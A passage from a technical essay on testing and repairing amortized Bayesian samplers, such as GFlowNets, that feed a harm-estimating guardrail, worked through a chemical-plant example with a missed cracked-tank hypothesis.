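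A candidate may also score so low that a correct sampler would hardly ever draw it, so its absence isn't evidence of either fault. How low a theory must score before the engineer can ignore it depends on the guardrail. Theory A and theory B (the sticking valve) together score 0.000795. Any further theory with a 90% harm probability and a score above about 0.000035 would raise the average harm probability above the 5% threshold, so the engineer should care about theories that score much lower than C.

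Detailed theories need to be grouped before their draws are counted. Suppose the class contains 1,000 versions of C, one for each possible position of the crack, and they share C's score equally. A correct sampler draws any one version about once in 5,000 draws, so that version's absence from 1,000 draws is only weak evidence of a sampler failure. But if none of the 1,000 draws included a crack in any position, that would be very strong evidence that the sampler is missing C.

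If the probability with which the sampler draws a theory can be computed, the engineer doesn't need to count draws. Prior times likelihood, divided by that probability, should again equal the same evidence for every theory. BayesFlow, the software library that Kühmichel and colleagues describe, uses the spread between these values to measure the sampling network's error. If the network draws C once in 10,000 times, the value for C is 2, about 2,500 times the value for A or B. The error shows up only when somebody injects C. BayesFlow can also use a second network to supply the likelihood, but then a mismatch may come from that network, so an exact likelihood is better where one exists.

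### Running a slower sampler on the same model

An engineer with no candidate in mind can run a slow reference sampler with the same prior, likelihoods and readings as the trained sampler. If C is in the class and the reference sampler finds it, the reference sampler gives a harm estimate of 19.1% and evidence of 0.000995, while the trained sampler gives 1.2% and 0.000795. If C is outside the class, both samplers give a harm estimate of 1.2% and evidence of about 0.000803.

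The harm estimates differ by a factor of 15 here and the evidence by only a fifth, so the evidence is useful only if the reference can estimate it precisely. It is still worth comparing because a missed theory might predict the same harm as A for the present action but a different harm for the next one. In that case, only the evidence would show that something is missing.

A comparison of this kind exposed errors that calibration on 1,000 simulated datasets had not. In *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, Kucharský and Bürkner (2025) trained a network on a model of people who make 400 quick decisions and switch between guessing and careful thought. They then ran the network on real data from 11 participants and compared its draws with those of Stan, a standard program for Markov chain Monte Carlo. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of draws apart, where a score of 0.5 again means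 chance. It scored between 0.55 and 0.71 for eight participants, 0.82 for a ninth, and at least 0.98 for the other two.

For one of the two worst cases, Stan's posterior lay in the tails of the prior for two parameters, and the network greatly underestimated both. The model class included the values Stan found, but the training simulations rarely did. The network and Stan still agreed almost perfectly about which of that participant's decisions were guesses. A large error in the posterior can leave a particular conclusion intact, so the engineer should compare harm estimates as well as posterior draws.

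Stan took about 15 minutes for all 11 participants, and the network took about 40 seconds. That delay could be acceptable in a guardrail for a few serious proposals, but a large class of theories would take far longer.

The reference can also miss C, because Markov chains can get stuck among other theories, a problem Kucharský and Bürkner note for models like theirs. If both samplers miss C, both give 1.2%, as they would if C were outside the class. The engineer should therefore start some chains at injected candidates and others at theories drawn from the prior, because chains started only from the trained sampler's draws begin at A and B and may never reach C.

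### Comparing simulated readings with the real ones

If the two samplers agree, the engineer still has to check whether the model can account for the readings. In a posterior predictive check, the engineer draws theories from the posterior, simulates new data from each and compares the simulated data with the real data. Kelly and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the model can reproduce the data's essential features.

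In the earlier example, each of five readings shows a spike with probability 0.8 under C and 0.1 under A or B. Suppose the real run has three spikes. Only 0.9% of runs simulated from A or B have three or more spikes, so a posterior without C reproduces the data badly. If C has its proper posterior weight of about 20%, about 20% of simulated runs have three or more spikes, and the real run is not unusual.

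The check can tell the two failures apart if its theories are drawn by a sound reference sampler, because it then fails only if C is outside the class. The trained sampler's draws contain only A and B whether C is outside the class or missed by the sampler, so with those draws the check fails either way. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*. They found that checks based on a trained network's posterior are unreliable because that posterior can look legitimate when the model is wrong.

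A poor match can occur even when no theory is missing. If 1% of tanks are cracked, about half of all runs with three or more spikes come from intact tanks. The result also depends on which feature the engineer compares. For example, a check on average pressure could miss a pattern of spikes.

### How a wrong model causes inference errors too

The reference comparison does not separate the two faults cleanly, because a wrong model can also affect the sampler by causing the drift described earlier, in which a trained network departs from the exact posterior.

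Schmitt and colleagues measured this drift with another model of quick decisions. They trained a network on clean simulations, then replaced 10% of the responses in the test data with kinds of response the model did not include. Stan used the same wrong model as the network, so the distance between their posteriors measures only the network's inference error.

| Test data | Median distance from Stan's posterior |
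|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 |
| 10% very slow responses | 0.55 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 |
| 10% a mixture of both | 1.90 |

An engineer who finds that the trained sampler disagrees with the reference can't conclude that only the sampler needs work, because a theory missing from the model class may have caused the sampler's error. The engineer still needs to run the predictive check, using draws from the reference.

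### Detecting data unlike the training simulations

Several methods test for such unfamiliar data directly. They require little enough computation to run on every query, but an alarm can have more than one cause.

#### Distance between summaries

Many amortized estimators use a summary network to compress the data into a short list of numbers and an inference network to turn that list into a posterior. Schmitt and colleagues train the summary network so that, across simulated datasets, each number in the list follows a standard normal distribution. They then measure how far the summaries of real data lie from those of simulated data, and flag the real data if this distance exceeds 95% of the distances expected for data simulated from the model.

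Schmitt and colleagues tried this on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany and on three versions of it, each with one component removed. From a single simulated time series, the test detected the altered versions 99.8%, 79% and 63% of the time. With five series, it detected all three almost every time. The test did not flag the real German data from March and April 2020, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That seems too strong, because the real data were a single series, and with one series the test misses one of the altered versions 37% of the time.

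The number of summaries also affects what the test detects. In a simpler experiment, a network had to estimate two averages from 100 observations, and the real data had a different spread from the one the model assumed. With two summaries, just enough for the task, the test gave no alarm. The network's posterior also stayed close to the exact posterior of the wrong model, because the summaries left out the spread. With four summaries, the test detected the difference, but the network's inference error grew. When the test gives no alarm, the network may therefore be accurately computing the posterior of a model that omits the true explanation.

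A larger distance doesn't always mean a larger error either. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4 and their digit labels. Unusual styles of those digits gave a distance of 0.165 and an average error of 0.896. Images of the digit 9, which was not in the training data, gave a larger distance of 2.47 but a smaller average error of 0.693.

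An alarm also doesn't prove that the true explanation is missing from the class. The test compares real data with the model's simulations, weighted by the prior. Only 1% of the plant's simulated tanks are cracked, so readings from a cracked tank may look unusual even when C is in the class. Conversely, O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, warn that a wrong model can yield summaries that look normal if the real data fall within the simulator's range. They add that a single observation gives little information about the gap between simulator and reality. Readings from many tanks would give more.

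#### Disagreement among networks

Networks that agree on familiar data may disagree on unfamiliar data. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni use this disagreement as a warning sign in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025). They trained five networks to estimate a constant from ten noisy measurements. On familiar data, the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two networks' posteriors was about 0.07, which corresponds to estimates about 0.37 standard deviations apart.

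They then gave the measurements a bump that no training simulation had contained. The networks' disagreement rose visibly above 0.07 once the bump's height passed about 1.3 times the noise in a single measurement. A classical chi-squared test, which checks whether the measurements scatter around the best-fitting constant as much as the noise predicts, would have been about as sensitive. Alvey and colleagues recommend such tests as a first check because they take less computation. With the ensemble, though, nobody has to specify in advance what a good fit looks like.

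Agreement between networks is weak evidence of accuracy, because they may all have converged on the same wrong answer. Five networks that never draw C all give A 75.5% and B 24.5%, and the divergence between any two of them is zero. If one network finds C and the others draw it once in 10,000 draws, the divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. It is 1.35 when the draws come from the network that found C, and 0.22 when they come from one of the others. Alvey and colleagues computed only one direction for each pair, because the two directions differed little in their experiments. An engineer looking for missed theories should compute both.

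#### The amortized workflow

Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, combine several of these tests, and BayesFlow 2 includes all the components. After calibration on simulated data, the workflow handles each real dataset as follows:

1. Measure how far its summary lies from the average training summary, allowing for how the summaries vary. Accept the network's draws unless the distance is in the top 5% of those seen in training.
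2. Otherwise, weight each draw by its prior times likelihood, divided by the network's probability for it. Accept the weighted draws if a statistic called k-hat, which grows when a few weights dominate the rest, is at most 0.7.
3. Otherwise, run many Markov chains, starting from the network's draws.

Kucharský and Bürkner's results give some idea of how well the first two steps work. Their summary test, a version of Schmitt and colleagues' test with a 10% false-alarm rate, flagged four of the 11 participants, including the three for whom the network's draws differed most from Stan's. K-hat was above 0.7 for those three, at 3.81, 1.61 and 0.76.

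The workflow suits an analyst with tens of thousands of datasets, for whom running Markov chains on each would be too slow. It is a poor safeguard against a sampler that never draws C. If the readings look familiar, the workflow accepts the draws at once. If they look unfamiliar, it checks the weights, but those of A and B are both 0.000795, and equal weights are the best possible result. Either way, the workflow would accept an estimate of 1.2%. Even if the network drew C once in 10,000 times, there would be an 82% chance that 2,000 draws contained no C to make the weights unequal.

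Li and colleagues point out that such networks tend to produce draws that are too spread out when they are insufficiently trained, so they are less likely to miss an explanation completely than methods that favour a few good explanations. But even an unlikely omission can matter for a guardrail. For an action that could cause severe harm, the engineer should run the injection test and the reference sampler even when the automatic checks detect no problem.

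### Reading the results together

The table gives the results to expect at the plant if the reference sampler works. In the last row, the class lacks C and the sampler also misses B.

| Fault | Injection test | Reference sampler compared with trained sampler | Data simulated from the reference's draws | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | C scores 0.0002 and makes up about 20% of draws | Both give 19.1%, with evidence of 0.000995 | Resemble the readings | Use the estimate |
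| Sampler | C scores 0.0002, but the sampler never draws it | 19.1% and 1.2%, with evidence of 0.000995 and 0.000795 | Resemble the readings | Repair the sampler |
| Model | The class cannot express or score C | Both give 1.2%, with evidence of 0.000803 | Do not resemble the readings | Extend the class, then test the sampler on C |
| Both | The class cannot express or score C; B scores 0.0002, but the sampler never draws it | 1.2% and 1.0%, with evidence of 0.000803 and 0.000606 | Do not resemble the readings | Extend the class, retrain the sampler and repeat every test |

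If the reference sampler also misses C, the results look like a model fault in every column except the injection test. In that test, C would still score 0.0002, which proves that it is in the model class. This is a good reason to start with injection whenever someone has a candidate hypothesis.

When the sampler is at fault, developers also need to know which part of it failed. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) introduces a diagnostic that distinguishes failures of the summary network from failures of the inference network. At the plant, if the summary network discarded the spikes, the inference network could not recognise a crack.

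When the model is at fault, collecting more of the same readings generally doesn't help, as *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) also notes. Kelly and colleagues suggest reconsidering key assumptions or expanding the model, but warn against adding complexity indiscriminately. The unexplained spikes at the plant are a clue about what to add.

### Theories that differ only about harm

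No test on past data can separate two theories that give all of those data the same probability. Suppose the plant has never run the tank above 10 bar, and the agent proposes running it at 12. Theories A and W assume the same noisy sensor, but A assumes the weld is sound, while W assumes it holds up to 10 bar and fails at 12. The two theories make identical predictions about every reading at or below 10 bar.

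The readings therefore leave the odds between A and W at their prior value. Any test computed from the readings is equally likely to flag a tank under either theory, so if it flags 5% of sound tanks, it also flags 5% of tanks with a bad weld. The same reasoning applies to the earlier theories about whether harm reports track ruptures or alarms, for as long as the alarm works.

What the engineer can still discover depends on whether the sampler missed W or the class excludes it. If W is in the class with a tenth of A's prior, it scores 0.00006, and a correct sampler draws it a tenth as often as A. The injection test and the reference sampler can show that the trained sampler misses W, because they check the computation and don't need the data to favour W. If W is outside the class, the readings don't reveal it. The samplers agree, the simulated data resemble the real data as closely as they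 would with W included, and nothing makes the members of an ensemble produce different results. The engineer can find the problem only if somebody thinks of W and finds that the class cannot express it.

Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, point out that a scientific simulator can similarly reproduce the observed data and still give biased estimates of the physical quantity researchers care about. They correct the estimates with a small set of calibration pairs, each made up of a real observation and the true value of that quantity, known from controlled experiments or highly accurate simulations.

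The plant could build such a set by recording readings from several tanks and then inspecting their walls and welds. This would help with cracks, but it would not separate A from W unless the inspection could reveal how a weld behaves at 12 bar. Engineers could test a retired tank with the same kind of weld at 12 bar, where the two theories predict different outcomes. There may be no equivalent test for harms that nobody can safely provoke, even on a small scale, and the estimate then depends on the prior probability people gave to a theory like W.

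## Repairing a sampler that misses supported hypotheses

If the injection test shows that theory C (the cracked wall) scores 0.0002 but the sampler never draws it, the developers have to repair the sampler. Most repairs change which theories the network trains on, because the usual GFlowNet loss can be close to zero even when the sampler misses C.

### The trajectory balance loss

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced the loss that most later work uses. For one complete sequence of building steps, it is

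loss = [log(Z × P_F ÷ (R × P_B))]²

The terms are:

- R, the reward of the finished theory, which is prior times likelihood;
- P_F, the probability that the network takes exactly these steps in this order;
- P_B, the probability assigned to these steps among all the ways of building the same theory;
- Z, the network's estimate of the total reward over all theories.

If there is only one way to build each theory, as with text written from left to right, P_B is 1 and P_F is the probability q that the network draws the theory. The loss is then [log(Z × q ÷ R)]².

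If the loss is zero for every theory, then Z × q = R for every theory. The values of q add up to one, so summing both sides over all theories shows that Z is the true total reward and q = R ÷ Z is the exact posterior. Whitammer and colleagues proved the same result for objects that the network can build in many ways. The proof requires zero loss on every possible sequence, but their algorithm trains on sequences that the network itself generates, sometimes with extra randomness.

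### How training can converge without C

Suppose the plant's network has learned a total of 0.000795 and draws C once in a million times.

| Theory | Reward | Probability of a draw | Loss | Contribution to the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (noisy sensor) | 0.000600 | 75.5% | 0 | 0 |
| B (sticking valve) | 0.000195 | 24.5% | 0 | 0 |
| C (cracked wall) | 0.000200 | 0.0001% | 155 | 0.00015 |

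The loss on C is very large, but the average loss over the network's own draws is only 0.00015, so most developers would conclude that training had finished. The average gradient with respect to the score that the network gives C is about 0.000025. It would be about 5 if training drew C with its exact posterior probability.

Even that tiny average is misleading, because training uses a finite number of draws. If the sampler draws C with a probability of one in a million, C has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 draws, whether its exact posterior is 20% or 99%. In the other 99% of cases, C contributes nothing to the gradient. The developers would need about 700,000 draws for an even chance of seeing C at least once.

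*Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem by dividing objects into an easy-to-reach group and a hard-to-reach group. The average loss is the sum of two terms, one for each group, and each term is the probability of drawing from the group times the average loss within it. Training fits the easy group first, so its term goes to zero. The hard group's term stays small however badly the network fits that group, because the network rarely draws from it.

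Training on the network's own draws also has the same average gradient, up to a constant factor, as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sampler to the exact posterior. Leaving out C altogether adds only 0.22 to this divergence, the same small gap that made the lower bound on the evidence a poor test.

Running the same network on more computers doesn't help much. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that the expected number of draws to reach an object is one divided by its probability, which grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps. If reaching a theory takes six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, the network will sample it on average once in a million draws.

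A sampler can also miss hypotheses because its network cannot represent the target distribution. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) describes a graph-building network that cannot distinguish two possible next edges, so it has to give both resulting graphs the same probability, however much it explores. When the network was also allowed to use the order in which earlier edges were added, it could match any target. Developers can check for this kind of fault by training directly on C. If the loss on C stays high, they need a more expressive network.

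### Exploratory and replayed training data

The trajectory balance loss has the same minimum whatever distribution the training sequences come from, as long as every sequence has some chance of appearing and the network can represent the answer. Developers can therefore train on theories from any source without reweighting them.

The simplest way to use this freedom is to make the network choose a random option at some steps. This works poorly if C needs several unlikely choices in a row. Suppose it needs six choices, each among ten options, and the network gives the right options almost no probability. If the network chooses at random in 10% of steps, it takes each right option about 1% of the time and all six about once in a trillion attempts. Choosing at random at every step raises that only to one in a million. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) makes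 the same objection to random exploration.

In the grid experiments in *Boosted GFlowNets*, the rewards formed two rings on a grid of 31 by 31 cells, and an ordinary GFlowNet found only the inner ring. Adding noise during training changed the GFlowNet's distance from the target only slightly, from 0.0017 without noise to 0.0016 with the most noise tried.

More elaborate methods train a second network to explore. *Avoid What You Know* describes two of them. Adaptive Teachers looks for objects that have a high reward and on which the main network has a high loss, and Sibling Augmented GFlowNets adds a bonus for novelty. C's loss of 155 would make it an excellent target for a teacher, but the teacher can't learn this until it has built C or something similar. *Particle GFlowNets* (2026) notes that such methods also take a lot of computation. According to *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026),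 research on GFlowNet exploration has been mostly empirical, so there is little theory for predicting how long a search must last.

Replay stores past sequences and trains the network on them again. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes using replay to infer networks of causal links. The sampler collects sequences, taking some steps at random, and then trains on batches from the store. If C turns up once, the network can learn from it thousands of times, but replay cannot supply a theory the sampler has never produced. *Beyond the Proxy* (2025) tested three standard losses on fixed sets of 1,500 stored sequences from a grid of 4,096 cells. Training converged poorly and found few of the high-reward regions, even when the sequences came from an expert.

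Once somebody has injected C by hand, the developers can add it to the store, which should repair that particular omission quickly.

### Flattened rewards for exploration only

A search can also flatten the reward by raising it to a power β below one. This narrows the gap between good and mediocre theories, so the explorer spends more time on mediocre ones and can pass through them to reach good theories further away.

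When C needs ten extra bits, its exact posterior is only 0.025%. With β = 0.5, an explorer that sampled exactly in proportion to the flattened reward would draw C about 1.1% of the time, 46 times as often as under the exact posterior. The developers would then train the main network on the theories the explorer finds, using the original reward. They should not use the flattened distribution for the harm estimate itself, because that would change the probabilities the estimator assigns to the theories (see the next section).

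The contribution of flattening is hard to judge. *Avoid What You Know* allows for flattening in the explorer's reward, but its peptide experiment used β = 1, which means no flattening, so the gains there came from other parts of the method.

### Correcting the draws with sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo builds many objects in parallel and gives each a weight. The weight rises when a partly built object looks more promising than the network's probability of building it would suggest. The procedure then copies objects with high weights and drops those with low ones. In *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the network on the results, and it then makes better proposals for the next round. They also store past draws and replay them in proportion to their weights.

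Their main experiments used continuous distributions, including one with 40 peaks in five dimensions. They measured coverage with the upper evidence bound, where lower is better. Training on the network's own draws gave 3,157, and an unweighted store did no better, at 3,267. A weighted store reduced the bound to 1,183, sequential Monte Carlo reduced it to 30, and the two combined reduced it to 2.3. The lower evidence bound worsened from −5.2 to −11.5, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen the sampler that missed most of the peaks.

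The method can be unstable. In 50 dimensions, sequential Monte Carlo without the store failed on a similar target, and on another the weighted store alone did worse than ordinary training. One cause is that a few weights can dominate. Suppose 1,000 draws include a single C from a network that draws it once in 10,000 draws. C's weight is about 2,500 times that of any other draw. The effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) is then only about 2. Choi and colleagues raise the weights to a power below one when this happens, which makes training steadier but biases the training data.

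Reweighting can give C more weight when it is drawn only rarely, but if none of the draws is C, the weights are equal and again don't show that C is missing. Training data from Markov chains that start from the network's own draws has a similar weakness.

### Training a second sampler on what is missing

A second sampler can be more useful if it isn't rewarded for theories that the first one already covers. *Boosted GFlowNets* freezes the first network and calculates the reward that network implies for each object, which is the normalizing constant Z times the probability of drawing the object. It then trains a second network on the reward that is left over.

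At the plant, the first network fully accounts for A and B, so the remainder is zero for both and 0.0002 for C. If the second network learns this, its total is 0.0002. The developers then draw from the two networks in proportion to their totals, 0.000795 and 0.0002, and C makes up 20.1% of the draws, which is its correct share. If the first network has missed nothing, the second network's total should shrink to almost zero and leave the first network's results unchanged.

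Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested two versions. One subtracts the first network's share from the reward. The other adds the two networks' shares and compares the sum with the unchanged reward. On the grid with two rings, a second network with the additive version reduced the distance from the target from 0.0017 to 0.00026. On a grid with eight peaks, it reduced the distance only from 0.0018 to 0.0016, and a third network reduced it to 0.0013.

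They also counted the distinct peptides (short chains of amino acids) found by each method that a classifier predicted would kill microbes. At the highest noise setting, one network found about 5,000. Adding a second network with the subtractive version raised this to about 60,000, but adding one with the additive version lowered it to 163, which contradicts the paper's statement that boosting helped in every condition. The results varied greatly between runs. At a lower noise setting, a single network averaged about 70,000 peptides with a standard deviation of 105,000, so the choice of noise and luck mattered at least as much as boosting.

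The later method in *Avoid What You Know* trains both networks together. It treats an object as covered if the main network's implied reward is at least α times the true reward. The explorer's target is zero for covered objects and the reward, possibly flattened, for all others. Dall'Antonia and colleagues call this condition divergent trajectory balance. With α at 0.2, which they used in several experiments, the plant's explorer would target only C until the main network gave C a fifth of its proper weight. The main network trains on draws from both networks, so it can then raise C's weight the rest of the way by itself.

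They compared the method with random exploration, Adaptive Teachers and Sibling Augmented GFlowNets. The method fitted the target best on a standard grid. In a space of about 10^13 peptides, it found roughly ten times as many distinct high-scoring peptides as the other methods. This is good evidence that the method discovers them faster, but the count does not show whether the network samples them in the right proportions.

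They also prove that if both networks have collapsed onto the same objects, the explorer's average gradient pushes it towards the rest of the space. The size of that push depends on how quickly the explorer's probability of sampling the rest changes with its parameters. For a typical network, this rate is tiny when the probability itself is tiny, so the explorer can still take a very long time to find C.

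### Populations of samplers

Younis and colleagues train many networks in parallel, each on its own part of the space, along with a classifier that divides every object's reward among them. The shares for each object add up to one, so drawing from the networks in proportion to the total reward each is assigned recovers the exact distribution if each network learns its own part. In a second version, networks also pass objects to the networks the classifier assigns them to.

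They tested this on a plant-breeding problem with 1,024 best genotypes. Each method had 262 million attempts in total, divided among 64 networks. The version with exchange found 39% of the best genotypes, independent networks found 31%, and networks that pooled their gradients found 20%. Without exchange, the new method did no better than independent networks. On a separate grid problem with a few small, distant peaks, no method improved with more networks, because the hard part was reaching any peak at all.

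The breeding problem has 20 positions with two options each, so there are about a million genotypes. Listing them all would have used 0.4% of the budget and found all the best ones. Learned samplers are meant for spaces too large to list, but the result shows how much a population can miss even after 250 times as many draws as there are genotypes.

Developers can also divide the space by hand. In *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026) divide it by a simple property, such as the number of building steps, and train a sampler to produce objects from each part. This improved convergence and coverage with negligible extra computation. At the plant, a sampler restricted to faults in the tank wall could not produce A or B, but somebody would first have to think of tank walls as a category. Da Silva and colleagues also prove that restricting a sampler to an arbitrary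 subset is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works for every division.

### When several samplers miss the same theory

Suppose each of five samplers has a 30% chance of missing a given theory. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.3^5 = 0.00243

or 0.24%. If they all share the same bias, it can be as high as 30%. Between these extremes, suppose that a shared cause makes all five miss the theory 15% of the time, and that other misses are independent. The chance that all five miss it is then about 15%, and adding more samplers can't reduce it below that.

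Younis and colleagues warn that starting networks from different random parameters does not guarantee that they will fail differently, since they train on the same reward. Developers can test the samplers on hazardous theories kept out of training and count how many of the same theories they miss. If each sampler misses about 30 of 100 theories, and 15 of those are the same for all five, the samplers are far from independent. Varying the network design, the order in which theories are built and the exploration method is more likely to reduce this overlap than varying the random seed.

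It also matters how developers combine the results. Suppose one of the five samplers finds C and the other four don't. The average of their harm estimates is

(19.1% + 4 × 1.2%) ÷ 5 ≈ 4.8%

which is below the guardrail's threshold of 5%, so the guardrail would approve the pressure increase. The developers should instead pool the distinct theories and weight each by its own prior times likelihood. This gives 19.1% as soon as a single sampler finds C.

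### Prefix collapse in language-model samplers

A language model that writes theories one word at a time can miss C because of its first few words. If almost every theory begins by describing a faulty sensor, the later words may vary widely without mentioning a crack. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) call this prefix collapse in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*. They attribute it partly to the loss, which gives one error for a whole text and little information about which words caused it. They also attribute it partly to replay that favours high rewards and so keeps repeating the same openings.

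The researchers add a term to the loss that estimates the value of each opening from the scores of its longer versions. They also choose stored texts for reward, variety and a range of lengths. In one test, a small language model had to write arithmetic expressions equal to 24. The researchers could list all of the roughly 6,400 solutions.

| Stored texts | Loss | Distinct solutions | Share of all solutions | Accuracy |
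|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for reward | Trajectory balance | 5 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Chosen for reward | With the new term | 247 | 3.9% | 99.1% |
| Chosen for reward, variety and length | Trajectory balance | 642 | 10.0% | 99.6% |
| Chosen for reward, variety and length | With the new term | 1,337 | 20.9% | 99.4% |
| Drawn from the full list | Trajectory balance | 5,198 | 81.2% | 91.9% |

Every answer the first sampler produced was correct, but it found only five of the 6,400 solutions. The best repair raised that number more than 250-fold but still missed nearly four fifths of the solutions. Training on examples from the full list did far better, even with the ordinary loss, so the main obstacle was finding the solutions rather than learning to reproduce them. No such list exists for theories about a chemical plant, so a sampler for them can't be trained this way.

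The new term also shifts the minimum of the loss slightly away from the exact distribution. Wang and colleagues show that the shift disappears as the term's weight goes to zero, so developers of a harm estimator could reduce the weight towards the end of training.

### Why no repair can certify full coverage

None of these methods can prove that a sampler covers a space too large to list. Suppose a training run has computed the rewards of ten billion theories and C is not among them. If C's likelihood were zero instead of 0.02, a run with the same random seed would produce the same network, losses and discoveries. The run's records therefore can't show whether C deserves a fifth of the posterior or none of it. A slow reference sampler does not remove the problem, because there is in general no tractable way to check that a Markov chain has sampled correctly, as *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*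 notes.

A guarantee requires some knowledge about the unexamined theories. Their combined score cannot exceed their combined prior times the highest likelihood any of them could have. At the plant, A and B leave 1% of the prior unexamined. If all we know about the likelihoods is that they cannot exceed 1, the missing score could be as high as 0.01, more than twelve times that of A and B together. If engineers could show that no theory gives the readings a probability above 0.02, the missing score could be at most 0.0002, which is still enough to block the action. With that limit, they would have to reduce the unexamined prior to about 0.16% to rule out an estimate above 5%. This may be possible for a short list of faults but is unlikely for theories written in natural language.

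### A stopping rule

Developers still have to decide when to stop looking. An assessor could defend the following rule, because it fixes the standard in advance and makes a limited claim:

1. Decide which omissions matter. At the plant, a missing theory that predicts certain rupture matters if its score is above about 0.00003.
2. Have people outside the training team write a large, varied collection of hazardous theories. Pick 368 at random, keep them out of training, and simulate readings for which each one matters. The sampler must draw every one of them at close to its proper rate.
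3. After the last round of training, run a million search draws with methods that differ from the sampler and from each other, including Markov chains started from the prior. None may turn up a new theory that matters.
4. If either test fails, retrain and start again with a fresh selection that is 69 theories longer, and lengthen the search in the same proportion.
5. If the budget runs out before both tests succeed, do not let the guardrail approve serious actions on the strength of a low estimate. Send them to a person.

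Lengthening the list at each attempt makes a faulty sampler less likely to pass through repeated testing. A sampler that misses 1% of such theories has about a 5% chance of passing a test with 300 of them, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If the first test uses 368 theories and each later test adds 69, the chance of passing starts at 2.5% and halves with each attempt, so the total chance over any number of attempts stays below 5%.

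A sampler that passes has probably learned to find at least 99% of theories like those in the collection. If the search with the other methods turns up no new theory that matters, those methods find one in fewer than about four of every million draws. The assessor should record both figures with a description of the collection.

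## Changing the update rule: tempered, generalized and safe-Bayes posteriors

A perfect sampler reproduces the exact posterior, which may still assign high probability to a wrong answer when the model class omits the true theory. Statisticians who expect their models to be wrong sometimes change Bayes' rule, either by giving the data less weight or by scoring each theory by something other than its likelihood. These changes correct several faults, but none of them adds a theory to the class.

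### Giving the data less weight

The tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η (the Greek letter eta), usually between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior of a theory = prior × likelihood^η ÷ (the sum of the same product over every theory)

Statisticians also call η the learning rate. With η = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. If the observations are independent, η = 0.5 makes two of them count as one.

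For some faults, this correction is exactly right. Suppose the plant's software logs every pressure reading twice, and the estimator treats the copies as independent evidence. It squares every likelihood and reports a 76.8% chance of rupture, as it would if a second run had given the same readings. Setting η to 0.5 undoes the squaring and restores 19.1%. Dependence is rarely this simple, but readings taken a second apart partly repeat each other, and a power below one can compensate for theories that ignore this.

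If the software logs each reading only once, using the same η of 0.5 discards real evidence. The readings are 20 times as probable under theory C (the cracked wall) as under theory A (the noisy sensor). Tempering reduces that factor to the square root of 20, about 4.5, and C's posterior falls from 20.1% to 4.9%.

| η | Harm estimate with C in the class | Harm estimate with C outside the class |
|---|---|---|
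| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 0 (prior only) | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Tempering can therefore make a harm estimator less cautious. With C in the class and η = 0.5, the estimate is just above the guardrail's 5% threshold, and with η below about 0.45 the guardrail would approve the pressure increase. If C is outside the class, the estimate cannot reach the threshold at any η, because it is always an average of A's 1% and the 2% of theory B (the sticking valve).

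Tempering pulls the estimate of harm towards its value under the prior, so it adds caution only when the data are evidence against the dangerous theories. Rare hazards usually have a low prior, so only the data can raise the estimate of harm, and tempering weakens the data's effect.

### False confidence

With a fixed η and plenty of data, the tempered posterior has the same centre as the ordinary one but a larger variance, equal to the ordinary variance divided by η. This comes from earlier results summarised in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026).

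Tempering can correct a credible interval without correcting the harm estimate. In the earlier example with data from two normal distributions, setting η to 0.5 doubles the posterior variance and raises the coverage of the 95% interval for the mean from 83% to 95%. But every theory in that class still assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 2, so the harm estimate still converges to 0.27% instead of the true 2.3%.

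A fixed η may also only delay false confidence. For the fair coin and the two theories that put its chance of heads at 0.8 and 0.2, each toss with η = 0.5 doubles or halves the odds between them, instead of multiplying or dividing them by four. After 100 tosses, one of these equally wrong theories has a posterior above 99% in 48% of series, compared with 76% under Bayes' rule. After 10,000 tosses, the figures are 94% and 98%.

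Frazier and colleagues avoid choosing η. Their "Q-posterior" scores each parameter value by the slope of the log-likelihood there, relative to how much that slope varies between observations. In large samples its credible sets have the right width whether or not the model is correct, but that width reflects only uncertainty about the closest parameter value in the class. The method also needs parameters that vary smoothly, so it could improve an estimate of a valve's friction but could not compare a valve theory with a sensor theory.

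### Scoring theories by a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replaced the likelihood with any loss that measures how badly a parameter value or theory fits the data. With a learning rate included, the generalized posterior is

generalized posterior ∝ prior × exp(−η × total loss)

where ∝ means "proportional to". They derive this form by looking for weights that make the average loss small without straying far from the prior. They also require that updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once. This requirement forces them to measure the distance from the prior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the formula follows. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood, the result is the tempered posterior, or the ordinary one when η = 1.

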